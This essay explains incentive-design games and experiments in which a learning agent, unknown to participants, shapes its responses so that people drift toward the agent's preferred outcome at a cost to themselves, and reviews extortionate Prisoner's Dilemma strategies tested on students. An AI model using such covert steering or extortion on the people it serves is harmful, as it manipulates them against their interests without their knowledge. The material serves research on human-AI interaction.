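A straight-line rule can't induce every outcome. At $h = 0$, $m = 22/35$ (about 0.63), the human's cost doesn't change when $m$ changes slightly, so the cost contour is parallel to the $m$ axis. A rule can't follow the contour's tangent there, because the tangent would assign every possible $m$ to the same $h$. The agent could still induce this outcome by punishing every other $h$, as in the finite games.

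### The price of keeping the rule

At $(0,0)$ the agent has no reason to depart from its rule, because no outcome is better for it. An agent that commits to its best action, however, has a reason to depart from it even when the human responds as planned. It holds $m$ at $-0.08$ while the human plays $-0.16$, and it could cut its cost from 0.016 to 0.0128 by moving $m$ to $-0.16$.

The agent has an incentive to break the rule when the human deviates. Suppose the human moves to $h = 0.2$. Under the rule, the agent plays $m = 1/11$ and its cost is about 0.026. If it instead copied the human and played 0.2, its cost would be 0.020. For a deviation of size $h$, the agent's cost is $\tfrac{18}{121}h^2$ higher under the rule than under its best action.

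The human also takes a risk by deviating. The human's cost rises from 0.096 to about 0.112 if the agent keeps to the rule and falls to 0.080 if the agent gives in. The possible loss and gain are both about 0.016, so trying $h = 0.2$ is worthwhile if the human thinks the agent will give in more than about half the time.

A harsher rule would make deviations worse for both the human and the agent. Under the rule "0 if you play exactly 0, and $-1$ otherwise", a human who responds optimally again chooses $h = 0$. But if their hand slips by 0.01, the agent has to play $-1$, and its loss is 0.51. Under the straight-line rule, its loss from the same slip is less than 0.0001.

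Ho and colleagues add that the follower may not believe a threat that would also hurt the leader. Zheng and Basar favour straight-line rules partly because such rules avoid explicit threats and constrain the follower only softly. They are also simple to calculate and carry out.

### When a straight line is enough

*Transactive Energy System* (2019), a paper on coordinating electricity resources through prices, defines the usual terms. A problem is incentive-controllable when some pricing rule gets the coordinator the outcome it would choose if everyone else were trying to help it, and linearly incentive-controllable when a linear or affine rule is enough.

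Ho and colleagues introduced the linear version and illustrated it with a regulated electricity company. The company wants its customers to use its full capacity, and it wants to earn the highest profit the regulator allows. It can achieve both by charging a price per unit plus a fixed charge. It sets the unit price equal to what one more unit is worth to customers at full capacity, so they choose to use all of that capacity. It then sets the fixed charge to bring its profit up to the limit. The unit price is the slope of the rule, and it alone determines how much customers use, because the fixed charge is the same at every level of use.

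Zheng and Basar prove that a suitable affine rule exists under fairly mild conditions. The follower's cost has to be smooth and strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, as in the quadratic game. It also has to change when the leader's action moves slightly from the target. The leader has to observe the follower's action and be able to announce and enforce its rule.

Zheng and Basar then relax the assumption that the leader observes everything. Suppose the agent is the leader and sees only the sum of two numbers the human controls. The human can split any sum however they like, so the agent may not be able to reach its favourite outcome. They show that, under similar conditions, an affine rule based on what the leader does see still achieves the best outcome available to the leader. In one example, the follower acts during the first half of a process, and the leader gets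 a single reading before acting during the second. Two rules induce the same behaviour. One shifts the leader's whole plan by a constant amount, about 0.69 times the gap between the actual and the expected reading, and the other spreads the correction unevenly over time.

Such choices arise because an agent that controls several numbers can usually produce the same leverage in many ways. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *A full characterization of the set of optimal affine solutions*, describe all the affine rules that induce a given target. A leader can then choose among them by another criterion, such as which rule makes its own outcome worsen least when the follower strays from the target. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (2022) extends the existence results to chains of command, in which a middle player follows the leader and leads the player below. It also gives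 an example in which the leader has infinitely many optimal rules.

*Optimal affine leader functions in reverse Stackelberg games* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2016) drops the requirements that the follower's cost be smooth and strictly convex. If the contour has a sharp corner at the target, several lines can touch it there without cutting through, and any of them that gives one $m$ for each $h$ can serve as the rule. But if the contour has a dent, a line that touches it at the target may enter the preferred region farther along, and the human will then choose a point there instead of the target.

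Groot and colleagues also prove that finding the best rule is, in general, at least strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This helps explain why the usual approach is to pick a target first.

That approach can leave out what the leader has to pay for the incentives it offers. *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* criticises earlier work for generally ignoring this cost. Once the leader counts it, the outcome it would choose if incentives were free may no longer be the cheapest to induce.

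### Limits on the agent's actions

The line $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$ requires the agent to reach about $-0.45$ when the cursor is at the left edge and $0.45$ when it is at the right. An agent that can't go that far may still manage with a bent rule, which follows the line near the target and flattens out once the agent reaches its limit.

Bending the rule works only if the agent has a wide enough range of actions. Suppose its action has to stay between $-0.03$ and $0.03$. The human can move to $h = -0.143$, where the agent's harshest reply is $m = -0.03$. Even then, the human's cost is about 0.0947, which is less than their cost of 0.096 at $(0,0)$. So no rule can keep them at the target, for the same reason that no rule in a finite game can hold the human below their security level. The bent rule works once the agent can reach about $-0.035$.

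When the agent controls one number and the contour is smooth, only one straight line is tangent to the contour at the target, so the agent has no alternative if that line exceeds its limits. When the agent controls several numbers, one optimal line may exceed the limits while another stays within them. Groot and colleagues recommend finding the full set of rules first, then discarding those that require impossible actions.

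### A wrong model of the human's cost

The tangent formula uses the human's cost function, and Groot and colleagues assume that the leader knows this function completely. In the quadratic game, a small error raises the agent's cost only slightly. If the agent uses a slope of 0.5, which is 10% too steep, the human moves to about 0.017 and the agent's cost is less than 0.0002. The agent's cost is flat around its minimum, so the increase from a small error grows roughly with the square of the error.

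Larger mistakes can remove most of the gain from having a rule. If the agent thinks the human cares only half as much about $m$ near the target as they do, it makes its rule twice as steep to compensate. The human then responds with $h = 0.17$, and the agent's loss is 0.0147, only slightly less than the 0.016 it could get by committing to a single action.

If the agent also gets the direction wrong and thinks the human wants $m$ to be lower, it can do worse than with no rule. If it had the strength right but the sign reversed, it would choose a slope of $-5/11$. The human would then move to about $-0.19$, and the agent's cost would be 0.057, nearly three times its cost at the Nash equilibrium.

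*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* addresses the case where the leader doesn't know the other players' utilities. Chasnov and colleagues' agent also lacked the human's cost function, so it had to find the slope by trying rules on people and observing their responses.

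## Three experiments in which a machine learned against people

Chasnov and colleagues gave the agent only its own cost function and the position of the human's cursor. They tested three ways of learning from this information, each on a different group of 20 people. One made the human the leader, another roughly doubled the agent's cost, and the last brought that cost close to zero.

The subjects came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. The instructions told them only to keep the bar as small as possible. The bar showed the square root of the cost, which made small differences near the minimum easier to see, and nothing on the screen showed the agent's action. Each subject received $2 for 10 to 14 minutes, regardless of the bar's size. At the start of each trial, subjects had to move the cursor to a random position, partly to check that they were paying attention.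 The analysis uses each subject's median action in a trial.

Chasnov and colleagues collected all the data in 2020. The results below come from their 2023 preprint, and the journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

### An agent that follows at different speeds

In Experiment 1, the agent reasoned in action space. Its cost falls as its action $m$ approaches the human's action $h$, so gradient descent closes a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the gap at each update:

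$$m_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,m + \alpha h.$$

The agent updated 60 times a second. Each subject played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. If the cursor stops moving, an agent with a rate of 0.003 takes nearly four seconds to cover half the distance to it. At 0.01 it takes just over one second, and at 0.1 about a tenth of a second. At 1 it copies the cursor at every update. The order of the rates was random. In one of the two trials at each rate, the computer swapped left and right so that subjects couldn't just return to a spot they remembered.

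At the slowest setting, people ended up near $-0.2$, the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, they ended up near $0.2$, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader.

At the slowest setting, the agent does not learn. Chasnov and colleagues fixed its action at $-0.2$, its part of the Nash equilibrium, so those trials test only whether people find their best response to a fixed action. The fastest setting tests whether people find their best response to the rule "copy me". People did well at both tasks. The learning rates in between show how much of the agent's reaction people take into account.

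Earlier work gave some reason to expect Nash play when people interact through movement. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play physical versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a rope-pulling game, and the pairs mostly ended at Nash equilibria. People who played both sides themselves, using both hands, found cooperative solutions. In Experiment 1, a faster partner was enough to move people away from the Nash equilibrium.

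If people had also followed the gradient of their own cost with the agent's action held fixed, speed wouldn't have mattered, because two such learners can settle only where neither gains by changing alone. Chasnov and colleagues therefore simulated a human who shifts the cursor slightly, waits for the agent to react, and then compares the new cost with the old one.

A short calculation shows what this does. Suppose the human judges each shift after the agent has made $n$ updates. By then the agent has covered a fraction

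$$s = 1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

of the shift, so to the human it looks like an agent following a rule with slope $s$. Once play settles, $m = h$, and the leverage condition from the previous section gives

$$h = \frac{22s - 10}{10s + 50}.$$

This is $-0.2$ when $s = 0$, $0.2$ when $s = 1$, and 0, the agent's optimum, when $s = 5/11$. An agent that only descends its own cost can therefore reach its optimum by accident, if it follows the human at the right rate. For a human who waits one second before judging a shift, that rate is about 0.01.

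### What the human can see

A follow-up study by Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found this dip in the agent's cost. It used new quadratic games in which the human, the agent or both controlled two numbers instead of one. Thirty people played each version in 25-second trials, with the agent adapting at rates of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Subjects saw a circle that grew with their cost. As before, when the agent adapted faster, median actions moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, and the human's cost fell. When both players controlled two numbers, the agent's cost fell close to zero at a rate of 0.01, then rose at faster rates. With that game's coefficients, the agent's optimum again requires $s$ to be about 0.45, so the result is consistent with people judging a move after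 roughly one second.

Trial and error could also explain the falling human cost, which Isa and colleagues interpret as a sign that quick responses help people anticipate the agent. When the agent reacts within a fraction of a second, people see its reaction almost as soon as they move the cursor, so they can find the best position by trying different ones, without anticipating anything. When the agent takes ten seconds, they would have to hold a position that looks worse and wait to find out that it lowers their cost.

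Another 30 people saw a display with more information, a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, with lighter dots marking positions of lower cost. The computer calculated the shades as if the agent's action would stay fixed at its current value, so the lightest direction pointed towards the human's best response to that action. People who saw the grid ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium than people who saw only the circle, and at the medium rate of 0.01 their cost went up. If the grid caused the shift, accurate information about nearby costs made people worse off, because it encouraged them to ignore how the agent would respond.

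However, Isa and colleagues compared the medians of two separate groups, which can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of a slower agent. They recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the grid. If the agent updated once per sample, as their algorithm implies, the same rate made it two and a half times slower with the grid. At a rate of 0.01, someone who waited one second would have seen about 45% of the agent's reaction with the circle and 21% with the grid. The slower reaction alone would move people towards the Nash equilibrium.

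### Acting on a conjecture

In Experiment 2, the agent formed a conjecture about how the human would react to it. Economists have used conjectures to study competing firms since Arthur Bowley introduced the idea in 1924.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of $1 - x - y$, where $x$ and $y$ are their outputs. If each firm expects the other's output to stay fixed, each produces 1/3 and the price is 1/3, which is the Nash equilibrium. If each expects the other to match any increase, each produces 1/4 and the price is 1/2, the same as under a monopoly. If each expects the other to cut output by as much as it expands its own, each produces 1/2 and the price falls to zero.

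These expectations can be wrong. A firm that expects no reaction produces $(1-y)/2$, so it does react itself: it cuts its output by half a unit for each unit the other firm adds. In general, a firm with conjecture $\phi$ produces $(1-y)/(2+\phi)$. The conjecture matches the actual reaction only if

$$\phi = -\frac{1}{2+\phi},$$

and the only solution is $\phi = -1$, the case with no profit. Firms that predict each other correctly earn less here than firms that wrongly expect no reaction. Critics have also objected that consistent conjectures don't fit the usual account of rational play in game theory.

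The agent in Experiment 2 estimated its conjecture from pairs of 20-second trials. In one trial it followed the rule $m = Lh$, and in the other it followed $m' = Lh' + \delta$, which has the same slope but a different constant term. It then divided the change in the human's median action by the change in its own:

$$\tilde L_H = \frac{h' - h}{m' - m}.$$

With a slope of 1 and a shift of 0.1, a human who responds optimally moves from 0.2 to about 0.183, and the agent's action rises from 0.2 to about 0.283. The ratio of the human's change to the agent's is $-0.2$.

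Next, the agent found the rule that minimises its cost if the human goes on reacting in this way. Its new slope is

$$L_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 - 2\tilde L_H}{1 - \tilde L_H} = \frac{1.4}{1.2} \approx 1.17.$$

By this calculation, the agent's cost should fall slightly, from 0.0200 to about 0.0195. Against a human who responds optimally, it rises to 0.031. The calculation assumes that the human still follows the line $h = 0.24 - 0.2m$, which describes how they responded when the agent's slope was 1. Under the steeper rule, each unit the human moves to the right raises $m$ by 1.17 units instead of 1. Because the human wants a higher $m$, they move to 0.244 rather than the predicted 0.195.

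The agent then repeats the mistake. The next pair of trials gives a conjecture of about $-0.35$ and a slope of 1.26, and the pair after that gives a slope of 1.30. Each update closes about half the remaining distance to 1.35, the slope at the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The procedure never compares the agent's cost before and after an update, so it continues even when the cost rises. The game has another consistent equilibrium, with a slope of about $-1.85$, but it is unstable and the updates lead away from it.

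With real subjects, the agent's average slope after ten pairs of trials was about 1.31, not significantly different from 1.35. Its conjectures did not differ significantly from the theoretical ones at any stage. The human's action rose from about 0.2 to about 0.25, short of the predicted 0.28. The preprint's text reports that this shift was not statistically significant, but its table of tests shows that the final actions differed significantly from both the predicted starting value and the predicted final value.

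### Searching over slopes

Experiment 3 also used pairs of 20-second trials, but this time the agent changed the slope. It followed $m = Lh$ in one trial and $m = (L+\Delta)h$ in the other, and recorded its own median cost in each. If the steeper rule had cost more, it made its rule flatter:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L - 2\,\frac{c_M' - c_M}{\Delta}.$$

The agent measures its cost after the human has responded to each rule. The measurement therefore includes both the direct effect of the new slope and the effect of the human's changed behaviour, which the calculation in Experiment 2 left out.

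At the starting slope of 1, the direct effect is zero, because copying is already the agent's best response to any fixed action. An agent that held the human's action fixed would therefore not change its rule. But when the slope rises, the human moves to the right, which raises the agent's cost at a rate of 0.06 per unit of slope. The agent's first update therefore lowers the slope by $2 \times 0.06 = 0.12$, to 0.88.

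The predicted paths of Experiments 2 and 3 start at the same point and go in opposite directions. The costs below apply when the human responds optimally to each slope.

| Updates | Experiment 2: slope | Agent's cost | Human's cost | Experiment 3: slope | Agent's cost | Human's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.88 | 0.013 | 0.086 |
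| 2 | 1.26 | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0.77 | 0.008 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.68 | 0.004 | 0.093 |
| Limit | 1.35 | 0.043 | 0.060 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.096 |

The agent that does better has no model of the human. It needs the cursor's position to carry out its rule, but it learns only from its own cost. But Chasnov and colleagues simplified its task by making every line it tried pass through the outcome with the lowest cost to the agent, so it had to learn only one number.

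An agent can also estimate the human's cost function and use it to calculate a good response, as the assistive robot in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* does. For a representative participant, the robot's estimates settled within about 20 seconds. The agent in Experiment 3 needed 20 trials of 20 seconds with each subject, but it didn't have to assume a particular form for the human's cost.

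After ten pairs of trials, the human's action, the agent's action and the agent's cost were not significantly different from their values at the agent's optimum. The slope averaged about 0.53, which was significantly different from 5/11 (about 0.45). This is partly because the experiment stopped too early. Even with an exact gradient, nine updates would have brought the slope only to 0.47. The gap in slope adds little to the agent's cost, which is below 0.001 if the human responds optimally to a slope of 0.53.

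Burden (2022) labelled this experiment "machine manipulation" in a talk about the three experiments, *human/machine interaction is a sensorimotor game*. He wrote in his slides that the machine can "coerce" the human to play any equilibrium. That is slightly too strong, since a straight-line rule can't induce every outcome. "Coerce" is also an odd word, because the subjects could put the cursor anywhere and were following the instructions.

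### Other starting points, targets and costs

In one of several variations reported in the preprint's supplement, twenty more people played Experiment 3 with a starting slope of 0 instead of 1. The slope had to rise this time, and it did. From the fifth pair of trials onwards, the middle half of subjects' actions included the agent's optimum. The agent's success therefore didn't depend on approaching a slope of 5/11 from above.

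Chasnov and colleagues also moved the agent's favourite outcome. They tried nine targets, combining values of $-0.1$, 0 or 0.1 for each player's action, and the actions again shifted towards the target. This time, the middle half of the actions included the optimum in the last three pairs. Only 18 people took part in total, so the evidence for any single target is thin. The targets also spanned only a tenth of the cursor's range, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could lead people to any point it likes.

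The last set of variations replaced the quadratic costs with curved ones based on the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use to describe production and preferences. The human's cost was

$$c_H = 1 - 2(1-h)^{0.175}(h + 1.1m)^{0.5}.$$

Sixty new subjects took part, 20 in each experiment. In the version of Experiment 1, the theory predicts that the human's action will move from 0.590 with a fixed agent to 0.429 with a fast one. In the version of Experiment 2, it predicts a further move to 0.392. For Experiment 3, Chasnov and colleagues gave the agent a simple cost that was lowest when both players chose 0.5. They report that people's actions shifted as the theory predicted in all three experiments.

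These results show that a straight-line rule can work even when the best responses aren't straight lines, which the main experiments left in doubt. The agent's gradient method works as long as the human's response to a small change in slope is steady enough to measure and following the gradient doesn't lead the agent to a poor local minimum.

### How close people came to the predictions

Chasnov and colleagues say that play converged to the equilibria, based partly on tests that found no significant difference. But such tests can miss a real difference when the data are too few or too noisy. A range of plausible values is more useful, and the published statistics are enough to calculate one.

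A t statistic is the observed mean minus a comparison value, divided by the standard error of the mean. The preprint compares each outcome with two equilibria. For the human's final action in Experiment 3, t is 2.1 when the comparison value is 0 and $-7.5$ when it is 0.2. These values are 0.2 apart, which equals $2.1 + 7.5 = 9.6$ standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.021 and the mean is about 0.044. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

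| Outcome | Predicted | Mean | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: human's action, agent fixed | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.21 to −0.15 |
| Experiment 1: human's action, agent copies | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| Experiment 2: human's final action | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| Experiment 2: agent's final slope | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.26 to 1.36 |
| Experiment 3: human's final action | 0 | 0.04 | just below 0 to 0.09 |
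| Experiment 3: agent's final slope | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.59 |

The evidence is strongest for Experiment 1, where the means are close to the predictions and the intervals are narrow compared with the 0.4 gap between the two equilibria. In Experiment 3, people's average had moved about four fifths of the way from 0.2 to the agent's optimum. The data are compatible with an average at the optimum, but also with one of 0.09, which is nearly halfway back to 0.2.

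The preprint lists 20 subjects for Experiment 3, but the statistics fit about ten data points. The t statistic divides the distance from the comparison value by the standard error, while Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, divides it by the standard deviation. The ratio of t to d should therefore be roughly the square root of the number of data points. This ratio is about 4.4 in Experiment 2, as expected with 20 subjects, but about 3 in Experiment 3. The reported P-value of 0.07 for the human's final action also fits ten data points. With 20, a t statistic of 2.1 would give a P-value of about 0.05, right at the threshold that Chasnov and colleagues used. Their finding of no significant difference from the agent's optimum may therefore depend on which number is correct.

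The test on the agent's final cost is hard to interpret for another reason. The cost can't go below zero, so its true average is zero only if every subject ends up exactly at the agent's optimum. Based on the preprint's statistics, the average fell from 0.020 to about 0.004, a drop of about 80% in under seven minutes of play. That is most of the reduction possible in theory, whether or not the agent reached the optimum.

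### An opponent nobody knew about

In all three experiments, people did close to what was best for them given the agent's rule, without knowing that there was an agent. Their comments afterwards are consistent with this, as none of the published ones mentions an opponent. People in Experiment 3 wrote that they liked the task and that it "just required focus". Across the main experiments and the Cobb–Douglas versions, 120 people rated their own performance on a scale from $-10$ for perfect to 10 for failure. The median was $-6$, so most people thought they had done well. The preprint doesn't separate the ratings by experiment, so they don't show whether the people whose costs had gone up felt any different.

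The experiments thus leave out most of the reasons a person might refuse to go along with a rule. Someone who doesn't know that another player is gaining at their expense can't resent it or decide to accept a higher cost to change that player's behaviour. Participants also received a fixed payment, so none of them lost money when their cost rose from 0.080 to 0.096. People who know they are playing against a program may behave differently, a possibility that experiments with repeated games have examined.

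Resistance would have worked in Experiment 3. Suppose a subject had kept the cursor at 0.2 in every trial, whatever the bar did. The agent's cost under the rule $m = Lh$ would then have been

$$c_M = 0.02\left[(L-1)^2 + 1\right],$$

which is lowest at $L = 1$. The agent would have found that flattening its rule made things worse, and its slope would have stayed close to 1. The subject would have kept a cost of about 0.080 instead of ending up near 0.096. To do this, they would have had to ignore the instructions in the short run, since at every slope below 1 the bar gets shorter if the cursor moves left.

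Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people could reduce the agent's advantage by reasoning about rules too, though the agent could then reason one level higher. They didn't observe this, and suggest that limited computing resources on both sides may explain why. A simpler explanation is that the subjects had no reason to try. The screen showed them a bar to shorten, but nothing on it indicated that the agent was using their behaviour to learn which rule to use.

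## Repeated rounds: rules that answer the last move

In repeated play, the agent can answer the human's previous move even though both players choose at the same time in each round. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability $\delta$, so neither player knows which round will be the last. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

An agent that picks its best action each round defects every time, as it did in the single-round game. The human's best response is to defect too, so each gets 1 per round, however long they play.

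Now suppose the agent commits to tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the human's last move. At the start of each round, the human only needs to consider whether the agent is about to cooperate or defect. At least one best plan always responds the same way to the same upcoming move, which leaves three plans to compare.

| Human's plan | Human's expected total payoff |
|---|---|
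| Always cooperate | $3/(1-\delta)$ |
| Always defect | $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$ |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | $5/(1-\delta^2)$ |

Always cooperating is at least as good as always defecting when $\delta \ge \tfrac12$, and at least as good as taking turns when $3(1+\delta) \ge 5$, or $\delta \ge \tfrac23$. So cooperation is the human's best response to tit-for-tat when the continuation probability is at least 2/3, which means the game lasts at least three rounds on average.

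Considering a single defection gives the same threshold. The human gains 2 in the current round. To get the agent cooperating again, the human must then cooperate while the agent defects, earning 0 instead of 3. This loss of 3 occurs only if there is another round, so defecting gives no net gain on average if $3\delta \ge 2$. When $\delta$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, the human does best by alternating between defection and cooperation, and below 1/4 by always defecting.

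If everybody knows which round is the last, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes. Both players defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. But this argument assumes that the agent is free to reconsider. Against an agent bound to tit-for-tat for ten rounds, the human's best response is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth. If the human also defected in the ninth round, they would gain 2 in that round but lose 4 in the tenth.

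Tit-for-tat became famous by winning a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes the tournament as a contest among strategies that theorists had proposed. Tit-for-tat's reputation has since declined. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that does well in all of them. But a tournament score depends on which other programs enter, whereas the calculation above assumes only that the human learns the rule and responds optimally.

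### Rules with one round of memory

A memory-one rule depends only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have ended, plus a probability for the first round. The four are usually listed in this order: both cooperated, only the agent did, only the human did, neither did. Tit-for-tat is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and "always defect" is $(0, 0, 0, 0)$.

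The rule $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, known as grim trigger when it opens with cooperation, cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. It makes cooperation the human's best response when $\delta$ is at least $\tfrac12$, instead of at least $\tfrac23$, because taking turns no longer works. However, if the human defects even once by mistake, cooperation ends for both players.

A longer memory gives a human no advantage against an agent that follows a fixed memory-one rule. Press and Dyson (2012) prove in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that whatever the human does, some memory-one strategy would have produced the same scores.

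They also found memory-one rules that enforce a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the human does. Their proof uses a determinant that these rules make equal to zero, so they called the rules zero-determinant. There is also a shorter proof.

Over a long game, the agent's probability of cooperating can't keep rising or falling, so its changes from one round to the next must average zero. If the agent has just cooperated, the change is its probability of cooperating next minus 1. If it has just defected, the change is that probability itself. The agent alone sets the change that follows each outcome, and the human influences only how often each outcome occurs.

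One of Press and Dyson's examples is the rule $\left(\tfrac{11}{13}, \tfrac12, \tfrac{7}{26}, 0\right)$. A player's surplus here means their payoff minus 1, the payoff each player gets from mutual defection.

| Last round | Agent's chance of cooperating next | Change in that chance | Agent's surplus | Human's surplus | Agent's surplus minus 3 × human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
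| Only the agent cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only the human cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column is 26 times the change. The change averages zero over a long game, so the last column does too, and therefore

$$s_A - 1 = 3\,(s_H - 1),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_H$ are the average payoffs of the agent and the human. The agent's surplus is three times the human's no matter how the human plays.

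Suppose the human always cooperates, and let $f$ be the share of rounds in which the agent does. Then

$$f = \tfrac{11}{13}f + \tfrac{7}{26}(1-f),$$

which gives $f = \tfrac{7}{11}$. The human gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of $21/11$, or about 1.91. The agent gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, for an average of $41/11$, or about 3.73. Their surpluses are $10/11$ and $30/11$, as the rule requires.

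The human can't get more than $21/11$, because the agent would then have to get more than $41/11$, and no mixture of the four outcomes gives both players that much. A human who always defects ends up with 1. So always cooperating is the human's best response, and it gives the agent more than mutual cooperation would.

The ratio does not have to be 3. Raising it moves the agent's best payoff towards $13/3$, which is also the limit for extortion in a single round, and moves the human's towards 1. At a ratio of 1 the two payoffs are equal, and tit-for-tat is one rule that achieves this.

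Another family of zero-determinant rules fixes the human's average payoff at any chosen level from 1 to 3. Under $\left(\tfrac34, \tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14\right)$, for example, the human averages 2 whether they always cooperate, always defect or toss a coin. Every action is then a best response, so the rule gives the human no incentive to behave as the agent wants. Press and Dyson suggest that the agent could create an incentive by slowly changing the level, raising it after behaviour it wants to encourage. No rule of this kind lets the agent fix its own payoff.

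Press and Dyson tested extortion on simulated opponents that kept making small changes to raise their own score. With a ratio of 5, all ten runs they show ended with the agent at its maximum of 3.94 and the opponent at 1.59. A person may instead suspect that the agent would change its rule if they held out. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But they write that holding out is futile if the agent has fixed its rule and "gone to lunch".

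### Sixty rounds against an unnamed opponent

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested such rules on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a program, with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents. The students didn't know how many rounds there would be or that they were facing a program. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a later reanalysis of the data, they were told only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds."

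The program used one of four zero-determinant rules. The strongly extortionate rule, $(0.692, 0, 0.538, 0)$, enforces the same three-to-one ratio as Press and Dyson's example but never cooperates after the human has defected. The mildly extortionate rule has a ratio of 1.5. Under the generous rules, both players get 30 cents if the human always cooperates, but if the human defects, the program's payoff falls further below 30 cents than the human's does. Under the strongly generous rule, $(1, 0.182, 1, 0.364)$, it falls three times as far.

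| Program's rule | Subjects | Program's payoff per round if the human always cooperates | Program's actual payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 14 | 30.0 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 16 | 30.0 cents | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as is mathematically guaranteed in a long enough game. But they earned less than the generous programs, because people cooperated in only 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the subjects facing extortion never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing generosity.

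Refusing to cooperate fully cost subjects money. Against the strongly extortionate program, they earned an average of €17.65, including a €10 show-up fee. Excluding the fee, that is just under 13 cents per round, while full cooperation would have paid about 19 cents. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that cutting cooperation by ten percentage points cost a subject 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. They describe this as a form of costly punishment. More than half of the subjects said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

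Hilbe and colleagues consider whether people lacked the time to learn which choices earned the most points. They answer that the generous rules were just as complicated and gave similar incentives. Going from always defecting to always cooperating does raise the human's average by similar amounts, from 1 to 1.91 points against strong extortion and from 2.23 to 3 points against strong generosity.

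The generous rule is easier to learn than the extortionate one. The extortionate program opens with defection and never cooperates after mutual defection, so to get it to cooperate, the human must first cooperate alone and earn nothing that round. Even then, the program cooperates in the next round only 54% of the time, and after mutual cooperation it defects 31% of the time. The generous program opens with cooperation, cooperates after 36% of mutual defections, and always cooperates after mutual cooperation.

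A person who just copies the other side's behaviour would therefore drift into cooperating with the generous program and defecting against the extortionate one, even with no view about fairness. The subjects behaved somewhat like this, cooperating 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. The experiment shows that people don't reliably find or choose the best response to an extortionate rule in 60 rounds, but the results can't be used to tell how much of that was punishment.

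### Five hundred rounds against a known program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, varied the two things that might explain the result. They split 256 students at Zhejiang University into eight groups of 32. Each student played for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds and was told the opponent was either "a fixed computer program" or "a fixed opponent". The program used either the strongly extortionate or the strongly generous rule from the earlier experiment.

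| What subjects heard | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| "A fixed opponent" | Generosity earned the program more | Generosity earned the program more |
| "A fixed computer program" | No significant difference | Extortion earned the program more |

In the 500-round games against a known program, the extortionate programs earned 2.94 points per round and the generous ones 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, the payoff from constant mutual cooperation, and over the last 60 rounds their average was 3.13. People cooperated about equally often with both types, 68% of the time with extortionate programs and 65% with generous ones. The three-to-one relation implies that people earned about 1.65 points per round against extortionate programs and about 2.75 against generous ones.

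On a common scale, the generous program earned about the same in both studies, 2.37 from the German students and 2.26 from the Chinese students. The strongly extortionate program earned 1.92 from the Germans and 2.94 from the Chinese. So the studies disagree because only the Chinese students gave in to extortion.

Subjects' cooperation with the extortionate rule rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred when they knew they were playing a program, but fell over the 500 rounds when they thought of the other side only as an opponent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine, and that a rule that acts at random takes a long time to learn.

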